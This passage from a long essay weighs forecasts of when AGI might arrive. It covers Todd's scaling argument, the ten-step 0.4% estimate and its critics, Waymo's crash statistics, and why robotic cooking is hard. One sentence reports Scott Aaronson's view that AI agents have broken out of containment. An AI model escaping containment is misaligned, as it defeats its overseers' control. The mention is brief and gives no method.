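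Altman has been vaguer about dates. He once spoke of "thousands of days", which could mean anything from five and a half years to about 25. In an August 2026 interview, he admitted that after GPT-4 he had expected AI to reshape the software industry quickly, but had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy (虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026)). He still handles his email by copying and pasting, although his company makes an agent that could do it. Around the same time, he told *TIME* that he now thought OpenAI might be on a short path to superintelligence, which he had not thought a year earlier.

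Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. Altman made his January 2025 statement just after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which solved about 25% of the problems on a very hard mathematics benchmark where earlier models had solved about 2%. He would have seen such results before the public did. But this kind of head start lasts only months, so a chief executive making a forecast about 2029 has to extrapolate like everyone else.

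Insiders also disagree with one another. METR found Anthropic's researchers very unsure how to interpret the company's data. In the same month that Hassabis shortened his forecast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its research. Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI when he co-wrote the argument, discussed below, for a probability of less than 1%.

Leaders also gain from predicting AGI soon, because the prediction attracts investors and staff. Marcus points out that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Other critics compare AI executives' forecasts to tobacco executives' statements about the safety of tobacco. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replies that a better comparison is asking carmakers how fast cars will be in five years. Carmakers know more about this than anyone, though they too have reasons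 to exaggerate.

Critics found a more specific sign of hype in the companies' revenue projections, which later proved too low. In 2025, Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, and OpenAI expected $100–120 billion in 2029. Microsoft was already earning about $250 billion a year, and a company about to automate most office work might expect more. Todd suggested that OpenAI kept its figure low because investors would not believe a higher one. A critic asked why anyone should then believe the company about AGI but not about money. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

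A biased witness can still provide some evidence. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of predicting AGI within three years if the company's data point that way, and a 60% chance if they don't. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the data point that way should raise it to 39% on hearing the prediction. Statements and actions that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. One example is Altman's admission about inertia, since he sells the product that people are slow to adopt. Another is Anthropic's delay to its next training run, which sets the company back at least six weeks. Altman also says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)), but he gives up little by saying so.

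### Todd's four drivers

Todd set out the best-known public argument for early AGI in March 2025. He argued that four things were driving progress and could all continue until about 2028.

The first was pretraining with ever more computing power. Each year, companies were using about four times as much, and better algorithms tripled what a given amount could do, so effective compute grew twelvefold. Over five years, it would grow about 250,000-fold, roughly the gap between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4. Todd expected another leap of that size by 2028.

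Reinforcement learning, which had just begun to work well for reasoning, could grow even faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on this stage of training its R1 model, and the largest companies could afford a thousand times as much. Models could also think longer about each problem (test-time compute). Todd estimated that they had gone from the equivalent of about a minute of human thought to about an hour.

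The last driver was agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory and tools so that it can work through many steps. A small gain in reliability at each step can make a big difference over a long task. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%.

Todd then argued that this growth could not last. A further tenfold increase in training after 2028 would need hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that would need trillions. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but making fifty times as many would be very hard. Researchers would also run short. So either AI would become good enough by about 2028–2032 to pay for its own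 growth and take over some of the research, or progress would slow and AGI might take much longer.

The argument leads to a long-tailed forecast like those described earlier. Todd thought the two outcomes were about equally likely, though his estimate for the early one varied from day to day between 30% and 80%. He was firm only that putting the chance before 2030 below 10% was overconfident.

By October 2026, Todd had reported that all four drivers were still working. He judged that about half of the specific numbers he had given were too slow and the rest were on track. The step from better models to AGI is weaker. Todd himself raised the objection that AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, ill-defined ones, which don't have quick right answers to train on. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only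 1.8 times as fast. Todd's main reply was that time horizons were growing, and that long tasks consist of shorter ones. As the section on trends explained, METR measures those horizons on tidy tasks, so their growth answers only part of the objection.

The slowdown after 2030 would probably also be milder than Todd claimed. He estimates that an advance as big as GPT-4's over GPT-3 takes 2.5 years while compute and algorithmic efficiency triple annually. If they grew by 50% a year instead, the same advance would take 2.7 times as long (log 3 ÷ log 1.5), or a little under seven years, rather than the more than 14 he gives.

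The limits have also moved. Todd asked whether AI could earn enough to pay for a $10 billion training run, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion. He also expected the largest run of 2028 to use about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. According to Kaplan's figures above, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a two-hundredth of that, so better algorithms have contributed more to progress than Todd assumed. Shortages of money, power and chips could still slow progress by limiting experiments, but the early 2030s look less like a deadline than they did in March 2025.

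### Ten steps to 0.4%

The most carefully worked-out argument for a very low probability is from 2023. Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, wrote it for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They estimated the probability that by 2043 there would be "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten things that had to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

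| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
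| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Faster learning is on the list because some skills take people years to acquire, and if AGI arrived in 2038, only a few years would remain before 2043 to train it for every job. The probability for running costs is low because of an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations a second, which would be very expensive to match. The probabilities for war, pandemic and depression are the chances that none of them delays transformative AGI past 2043, even if one occurs.

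Multiplying many probabilities gives a low result even when each is fairly high. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. The paper's ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%, which doesn't look especially pessimistic for any one step. The first five lower the result most. If nothing could derail progress, making the last five steps certain, the result would still be only 1.1%. If the first five were each 90% and the rest stayed the same, it would be 22%.

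Critics objected that the steps are correlated. Good algorithms make AI cheaper to run, and cheap AI gives companies a reason to build more chip factories. If two steps each have a 50% chance and always succeed or fail together, the chance of both is 50%, not 25%. Sanders replied that the estimates already allowed for this because they were conditional probabilities. The 46% for massive growth in chip production, for example, assumed progress on the earlier steps, and without that progress the estimate would have been far lower.

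That reply is mathematically sound, because the chance of A and B is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A, whether or not they are correlated. But the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. By the eighth step, the forecaster has to imagine a world in which seven things have gone right, several of which she thought unlikely, and it is easy to slip back into thinking about the world as it is. For example, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the 70% for war reflects the concentration of advanced chip-making in Taiwan, but Taiwan would matter much less if the world had massively expanded chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the figure might be too pessimistic. But raising it to 90% lifts the result only from 0.40% to 0.51%.

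The objection that the list leaves out other routes to AGI is far more serious. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that most of the steps were not separate requirements, because success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and very capable AI can work with mediocre robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average. If each number is equally likely to be above or below its average, this method gives 1 in 32, or about 3%. The right answer is 50%, because a high number can cancel out a low one.

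The list also includes five events that could derail progress and none that could speed it up unexpectedly. Ngo proposed adding the chance that some extreme event, such as a government crash programme, puts AGI back on schedule. Sanders agreed that this was reasonable and would give a much higher probability than the argument's 0.4%.

Defenders of the method point out that businesses often use it, for instance to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and that it works fairly well. But a visitor has to pass through every page to buy, and the company has measured how many drop out at each one, whereas for AGI both the list of steps and the percentages are guesses.

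Christiano also thought that the argument counted the same difficulty several times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence that the algorithms were not good enough and that learning from the real world was slow. Their estimate of the brain's computing power also implied that the cars' computers were far too weak. Any one of these problems would explain the slow progress. If three steps each have a 50% chance of success only because they all depend on solving the same problem, multiplying their probabilities gives 12.5%, when the correct figure is 50%.

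He added that the cars ran on about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Driving uses a good part of what a brain does, so by the paper's estimate of the brain's computation, this should have been far too little. Sanders called this an excellent argument but replied that the cars of 2023 had learned particular cities and coped badly with anything unusual. Driving as flexibly as a person, he said, might take a hundred times as much of the brain as driving the way they did. He was willing to lower the brain estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. An increase of 20 points would raise the final probability to 0.9%.

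Christiano and Sanders agreed that they disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders expected little speed-up from automating half of OpenAI's work, because 400 people doing the work of 800 would still have to wait for the same chips. The measurements at Anthropic described above suggest that AI is already speeding up research there more than Sanders's argument implies, but they don't show how far the speed-up can go.

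Even if the 0.4% estimate is correct, it has little bearing on most of the forecasts in earlier sections, because it also requires robots and low costs. The authors thought AGI without those requirements was far more likely by 2043, and they gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

### The sceptics and the events of 2026

The October 2025 essay that put the probability of AGI by 2032 below 0.1% based its case on arguments about large language models rather than a list of steps. It defined AGI as a system that is as reliable and creative as people, adapts to new problems as well as they do and learns from as few examples. It argued that language models mostly memorised, had done little for productivity, were poor agents and were gaining less and less from being made bigger, and that the benchmarks they did well on were easy to mark automatically. It concluded that AGI would need a different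 kind of AI, which nobody could take from first idea to AGI in seven years.

Several of these premises are now out of date. The essay noted that language models had never made a new scientific discovery despite producing trillions of words. Todd recounts that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The claim that agents don't work is also outdated, since they now complete software tasks that take a person a working week. The measurements of capability and pretraining loss described above don't suggest that progress is running out either.

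The argument about productivity has held up better. The essay cited a METR study in which programmers were 19% slower with AI. METR's later estimates show a gain, and customers now pay far more for AI, but Todd agrees that there has been no large effect on GDP or employment. The complaint about automatic marking also still applies. Tests by METR and Epoch AI show that agents remain much weaker at work that calls for judgement. The new theorems don't settle this point, because a mathematical proof is about the easiest kind of discovery to check.

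The claim about a different kind of AI remains untested. One reader objected that language models were little more than a paper or two in 2018, and seven years later they could pass almost any written exam. The essay's writer answered that they still weren't AGI after those seven years, which suggests a new approach needs longer. The reply is fair, but a single example can't support odds of a thousand to one.

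Marcus has kept to a narrower position. In September he wrote that AI had solved roughly none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024, some of which ordinary people can do, and that models still make things up. He had dismissed a 2025 forecast of progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", but that progress then took place. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) allowed that the system behind the October results might be a real step towards AGI, but said it might also be a clever use of proof-checking software with no value outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had published too little for anyone to tell.

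In December he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding (Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*). This contradicts Musk, but Hassabis's forecast starts in late 2028, so the best-known sceptic and one of the best-known optimists could both be right.

When Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots, Brooks called it a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near even 1% as productive as a person. This year's mathematics and software results have no bearing on his claim. It is a strong objection to an early date for HLMI, which includes physical work, but it barely applies to forecasts of an Automated Coder.

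In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is impatient with sceptics who keep changing their tests. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have said it was time to panic if, for example, AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium Prize problems. In his view those events have now happened, and many of the same people say they will worry only when AI does something else. He is right that people who name a test in advance should change their minds when AI passes it, but how much they should change them depends on why they chose the test. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Respondents may have assumed that it would take something close to general intelligence. Either AI is now much closer to general intelligence than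 they expected, or mathematics requires less of it than they thought, and we can't tell which from the proofs alone.

### What a justified 90% or 1% would need

A 90% forecast leaves very little room for things to go wrong. Suppose AGI by 2030 requires that nothing interrupts the growth of AI, that agents learn to handle work without checkable answers, and that they do so at an acceptable cost. For the forecast to reach 90%, each of these has to be about 96.5% likely, given the ones before it. The first is already hard to put that high. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030. If an invasion had an even chance of delaying AGI past the deadline, that risk alone would cap the forecast at 87.5%. To justify "almost certainly no later than 2030", Amodei therefore needs either a much lower estimate of such risks or a belief that AGI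 will arrive before they can delay it. He would also need direct evidence that agents can handle work without checkable answers, such as agents that do a range of ordinary office jobs for months without someone checking their work.

Anyone who forecasts a chance of 1% or less has to allow for the possibility that the argument behind the forecast is wrong. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the ten-step argument is sound, and would give transformative AGI by 2043 a 30% chance if it isn't. Her overall probability is 0.95 × 0.4% plus 0.05 × 30%, or 1.9%, nearly five times the argument's own figure of 0.4%. The same problem affects the October essay, whose writer was "upwards of 95%" confident that the chance was below 0.1%. If the chance is even 10% in the remaining 5% of cases, the total is about 0.6%.

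There is some evidence that people underestimate this kind of doubt. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers questions about AI in 2027 and had them give ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no answer could fall within more than half of them, even though readers were free to say "between 0 and 100%". Readers were similarly overconfident on every other question.

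Taking early AGI seriously doesn't require certainty in either direction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, estimated in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He thought these probabilities were high enough to matter a great deal, though they left about a one-in-three chance that it would not arrive this century.

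Very low probabilities are easy to justify when the deadline is close. A forecaster can give HLMI less than a 1% chance of arriving this month without a ten-step argument. To justify one over ten or twenty years, a sceptic would need to identify an obstacle that takes a known length of time to overcome, which better AI can't shorten. Physical work is the most promising place to look, because robots have to learn partly by trial in the real world, where they can't practise a million times overnight as a program can at chess.

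## Driving a car

Machines have come closer to taking over driving than any other large physical occupation. Of those occupations, driving also has the longest public record of forecasts that missed their dates. People in several American and Chinese cities can now order a driverless taxi. Driving is easier for machines than most physical work in one way, because a car has to avoid objects rather than handle them as a robot cook must.

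### What a driver has to do

Turning left across oncoming traffic involves most of what driving demands. The system must first perceive where every car, cyclist and pedestrian is, how fast each is moving, and what the traffic lights show, even in glare or darkness. Most developers combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Tesla relies on cameras, which the robotaxi company Waymo considers insufficient (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

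The system then has to predict what everyone else will do. An oncoming van might not stop at an amber light, and its driver may slow down if the car edges forward, so the prediction depends partly on the car's own plan. Finally, the system has to choose a path and revise it many times a second. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels about nine metres during a half-second delay.

Ordinary traffic gives plenty of practice at all this, but rare events take much longer to master. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars correctly treated thousands of junctions as four-way stops. But some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that cars were left waiting in the street.

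A demonstration also proves little because dangerous mistakes are rare. A prototype that makes one every 1,000 miles has a 90% chance of completing a 100-mile demonstration without any. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles, and one that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 4.8 million. If every dangerous mistake caused a serious injury, the prototype would have to become nearly 5,000 times more reliable to match human drivers. Its error rate would have to halve about 12 times, which would take 12 years if it halved every year. Most mistakes do less harm, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still large, and a demonstration would not reveal it.

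The remaining mistakes also get harder to find. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over five months, on average, to meet a situation that arises once in 10 million miles. Engineers can simulate such situations, but only the ones they have thought of.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as people. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet exactly that dangerous would get through any one mile without a death with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and through n miles with probability Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no more dangerous than that, it must drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have had only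 a 5% chance of doing the same:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

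Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, so they must have passed 275 million in July. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, put the total above 300 million by late October. That mileage doesn't prove that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. People have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles at a red light, one of them an empty Waymo. Excluding deaths that other drivers caused would be reasonable only if the human figure excluded them too. The national death rate also includes rural highways, where Waymo hardly drives, and Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles. In the Q&A that accompanies its safety data, Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

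Less severe crashes are more common, so using them to compare self-driving cars with human drivers takes fewer miles. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough.

Kalra and Paddock correctly concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. By early 2023, more than two years after opening its service to the public, Waymo had driven only about a million miles without a driver (Waymo, 2023). It drove nearly all its later miles while running a taxi business. In the spring of 2026 it added 50.7 million miles in three months, a pace that would cover 275 million miles in 16 months.

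### Crash rates in 2026

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the end of October, it operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as its next locations, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). In February, it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week.

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same places. The first three rows below come from its data for five cities up to June 2026. The last row comes from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which covers 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates used in that row.

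| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The third row means that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

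IIHS had to clean the crash data extensively before it could compare driverless cars with human drivers, as its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes. In the years it studied, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal safety regulator, while people often didn't report real crashes because they wanted to protect their insurance premiums. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles.

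The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different periods, so both may be right. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, close to Waymo's 82%.

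A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles driven by Waymo's cars found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo's cars are newer than average, which might explain some of this, but the reduction was still 90% compared with human drivers of recent models.

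Waymo's figures, which count every crash regardless of fault, show 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 169. The improvement was much larger at intersections, where the cars had 15 instead of about 404. Sceptics have suggested that robotaxis brake without warning and get hit from behind, in crashes for which the law blames the other driver. Sudden braking may partly explain the smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes, but it hasn't cancelled out the benefit.

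No comparable evidence exists for Waymo's American rivals. Regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Regulators can still act on particular failures. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to intervene, and began offering some rides without an employee in January 2026. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, about as many as Waymo gave in April of that year. Pony.ai and WeRide ran smaller Chinese fleets.

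### What a person can still do better

A tourist with perhaps a few thousand miles of driving experience can rent a car in a country she has never visited and, within an hour of landing, drive on the other side of the road to a village that no engineer has mapped. She may be nervous and drive less safely than at home. Waymo's cars can't make that kind of trip, even though they have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

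The engineering body SAE International calls Waymo's cars Level 4, meaning they can do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive under all conditions, but none exists. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparisons because it has driven too few miles on them, and the cities in its data get no significant snow. It began opening service in Denver in September, so this winter should produce the first crash data from regular service in snow.

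When a car can't interpret a scene, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it can also request help from a remote worker. The worker can tell it which lane is closed or suggest a path, but the car's software stays in control. The crash record therefore reflects both the software and the people helping it, and nobody has published a record for the software alone. This reliance on people matters less for safety than for cost, which depends on how many cars each worker can support, and for scale, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

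Waymo is still expensive. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. If the whole loss were Waymo's and it still gave 400,000 rides a week, it would be losing nearly $400 a ride. The true figure must be lower, because other businesses share the loss and Waymo has expanded since February. Much of the spending pays for growth. But HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers, and Waymo has not yet shown this, even in Phoenix.

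### Predictions from 2012 to 2019

Executives and engineers made many dated predictions about self-driving cars in the 2010s. These are some of the best known:

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | In 2017, invited residents of the Phoenix area rode with an employee at the wheel. The public could ride without one from 2020 |
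| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began rides with no employee on board in January 2026, in one city |
| Ford, August 2016 | Fully autonomous cars in high volume for ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company that Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | They provided 0.27% of all US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |
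| Rodney Brooks, roboticist, January 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032, even in a limited area | Waymo offered something very close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |

The list isn't a fair sample, because people remember bold predictions that failed, but its pattern is still informative. Brin came closest among the optimists because he predicted the least. He said people would be able to ride in a self-driving car, but not how many people or where. Zimmer's prediction required the cars to work, to be cheap and to exist in huge numbers, and three years after his deadline there were still fewer than a hundredth as many as it required. Brooks, the only sceptic in the table, predicted a date about eight years too late. A reader who learned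 from the other five only to distrust early dates would have made the same mistake.

These predictions also don't distinguish between a car that works in a demonstration, one that works without a driver in one city, and one that works anywhere. Waymo's history shows how far apart these achievements are.

| Waymo's progress | Year | Years since the 2010 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Drives ten 100-mile routes in California with an employee ready to take over | 2010 | 0 |
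| Carries one passenger on public roads with nobody else in the car | 2015 | 5 |
| Offers the public driverless rides in one city | 2020 | 10 |
| Operates in 15 US cities | 2026 | 16 |
| Can drive anywhere a person can | Not yet | More than 16 |

Going from a supervised demonstration to a public service in one city took ten years, five of them after the first ride without an employee in the car. The 2010 drives were far too short to measure reliability, so anyone who watched them and expected taxis within two or three years would have been wrong mainly about that.

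### How fast the service is spreading

Once Waymo's service worked in one city, later launches were much quicker. In the Phoenix area, the company began testing cars without anyone at the wheel in 2017 and opened the service to the public three years later. On 8 July 2026, Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, reported that Waymo would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Eight weeks later, it was gradually admitting riders in three of them (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By 14 October, 14 weeks after Holt's report, anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). San Diego was ready by then even though it had to wait until mid-August for state permission (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento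 and San Diego*).

Even so, short-term forecasts of Waymo's growth have been too high. In February, Waymo served six metropolitan areas and said new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine, all in the United States.

An extrapolation of its rides was no more accurate. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months. eWeek calculated that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026. The actual figure in February 2026 was a little over 400,000, so the doubling time had lengthened to about 15 months. The exponential trend had held for two years, through more than four doublings, and it slowed even though the technology had not failed. More rides require more cars, depots, permits and customers, and none of these grows as fast as software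 can improve.

In its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be autonomous at the end of 2030. The median forecast was 20% among experts, 12% among the public and 8% among superforecasters. The share at the end of 2024 was 0.27%. If total trips stay constant, autonomous rides would have to double about every 12 months for six years to reach 20%, and about every 15 months to reach 8%. The superforecasters' figure matches Waymo's pace between April 2025 and February 2026. The experts' figure needs faster growth, which the new cities might bring. Either share would be a big change for taxi drivers, but people would still be driving most trips about nine years after the date by which Zimmer predicted they would drive only a minority.

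### Whether the last few per cent still take a decade

On one reading of this history, the last few per cent of any difficult job take a decade or more, however impressive the first demonstration. The reliability arithmetic supports this reading, and so do the well-funded companies that gave up. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Some sceptics add that Waymo's engineers solve problems street by street, with detailed maps and special rules, and could not do this for the whole country. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would drive only about 0.007% of the nearly three trillion miles that Americans drive in a year.

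The other reading is that newer learning methods have changed the pace. Early systems relied heavily on hand-written rules. Developers now train large neural networks on recorded and simulated driving to predict and plan, so a lesson from one city can improve the cars in all of them. The fall from three years to 14 weeks is hard to explain if Waymo depended mainly on street-by-street fixes, because each new city should then take about as long as the last. The cars also seem to be getting safer. Subtracting Waymo's March totals from its June totals gives about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles for the spring, compared with 0.71 for all earlier miles.

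Learning methods only partly explain Waymo's quick launches, since the company also had $16 billion in new funding, years of experience with regulators, and a choice of which cities to enter first. The new cities are American, like the old ones, and mostly warm. The launches are good evidence that a system that works in Phoenix can soon work in Tampa, but weak evidence that it will soon work on an unmapped mountain road in Norway. London and Tokyo will be a better test, because the cars will have to drive on the left among unfamiliar signs and habits. If those launches also take weeks once the supervisors leave, the slow decade will look like the time needed to get the first city working. If they take years, sceptics will have a strong case that the cars rely more on learning particular places than on learning to drive in general.

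Forecasters who use driving as a guide to other work, as many sceptics of early AGI do, should also consider how much harm a mistake can do. A coding agent that fails one task in five can still be useful, because a program or a colleague can catch the error before it does harm. A car can't retry after a serious mistake at 40 miles an hour. The ten years from demonstration to service are therefore a better guide to surgery or roofing than to most office work, where an unreliable agent can start earning money long before it can work alone.

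## Cooking a meal

Forecasts that include physical work, such as those for HLMI, depend on the ability to handle objects, which self-driving cars don't need. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed an early test of this ability. A machine would enter an ordinary house it had never seen and make a cup of coffee, finding the coffee maker, the coffee and a mug, adding water and pressing the right buttons. Cooking dinner is harder because the food changes while the cook is working on it.

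### Pasta and a salad in a strange kitchen

Suppose a robot has to make pasta and a salad in a kitchen it has never been in. First it has to find the utensils and ingredients. The colander may be behind a stack of bowls in a closed cupboard, so the robot has to open doors with unfamiliar handles, move things aside and remember where it has looked. Then it has to open the packages. A bag of pasta needs a firm pull, but pulling too hard scatters the contents.

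To chop a tomato, a robot must hold it still without crushing it and keep its fingers clear of the blade. The tomato changes shape with every cut, so the robot has to keep track of what is left. It also has to work out the controls of the hob, notice when the water boils and turn down the heat before the pan foams over. People check pasta by biting a piece, but a robot would have to go by the time on the packet, or press a piece and judge how far it gives.

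A slow robot can solve some timing problems by planning ahead. If a person makes the salad in eight minutes while the pasta boils for ten, a robot that works 2.5 times more slowly needs 20 minutes for the salad and should finish it before the pasta goes in. Planning ahead doesn't help with draining the pan, because the pasta keeps cooking in the meantime. A person drains it in about 20 seconds, so a robot ten times slower would leave the pasta in hot water for three extra minutes.

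The robot will also make mistakes, and some of them can't be undone. It can rinse a dropped tomato, but it can't take the salt out of the water or uncook the pasta. Afterwards it has to clean up, and dried sauce needs more scrubbing than fresh sauce.

### Why handling objects is harder than moving around

In a February 2026 assessment of what robots can do, Epoch AI argued that moving around leaves more room for error than handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

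Even an error of a few millimetres matters once the robot is touching something. The force it applies is roughly

force = stiffness × distance

where the distance is how far past the surface the robot tries to push. Suppose the arm and a chopping board have a combined stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre. If the robot aims the knife 2 millimetres too low, it presses on the board with 40 newtons, about the weight of a four-kilogram bag of potatoes. If it aims 2 millimetres too high, the slices stay joined at the bottom. A person feels the board and stops pushing.

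Soft materials add another difficulty. Six numbers describe a plate's position and orientation, but a lettuce leaf can bend anywhere, so no short list of numbers describes its shape. Contact and bending are also hard to simulate accurately, so while a robot can learn much of what it needs for walking in simulation, it depends more on slow practice with real objects to learn to handle food.

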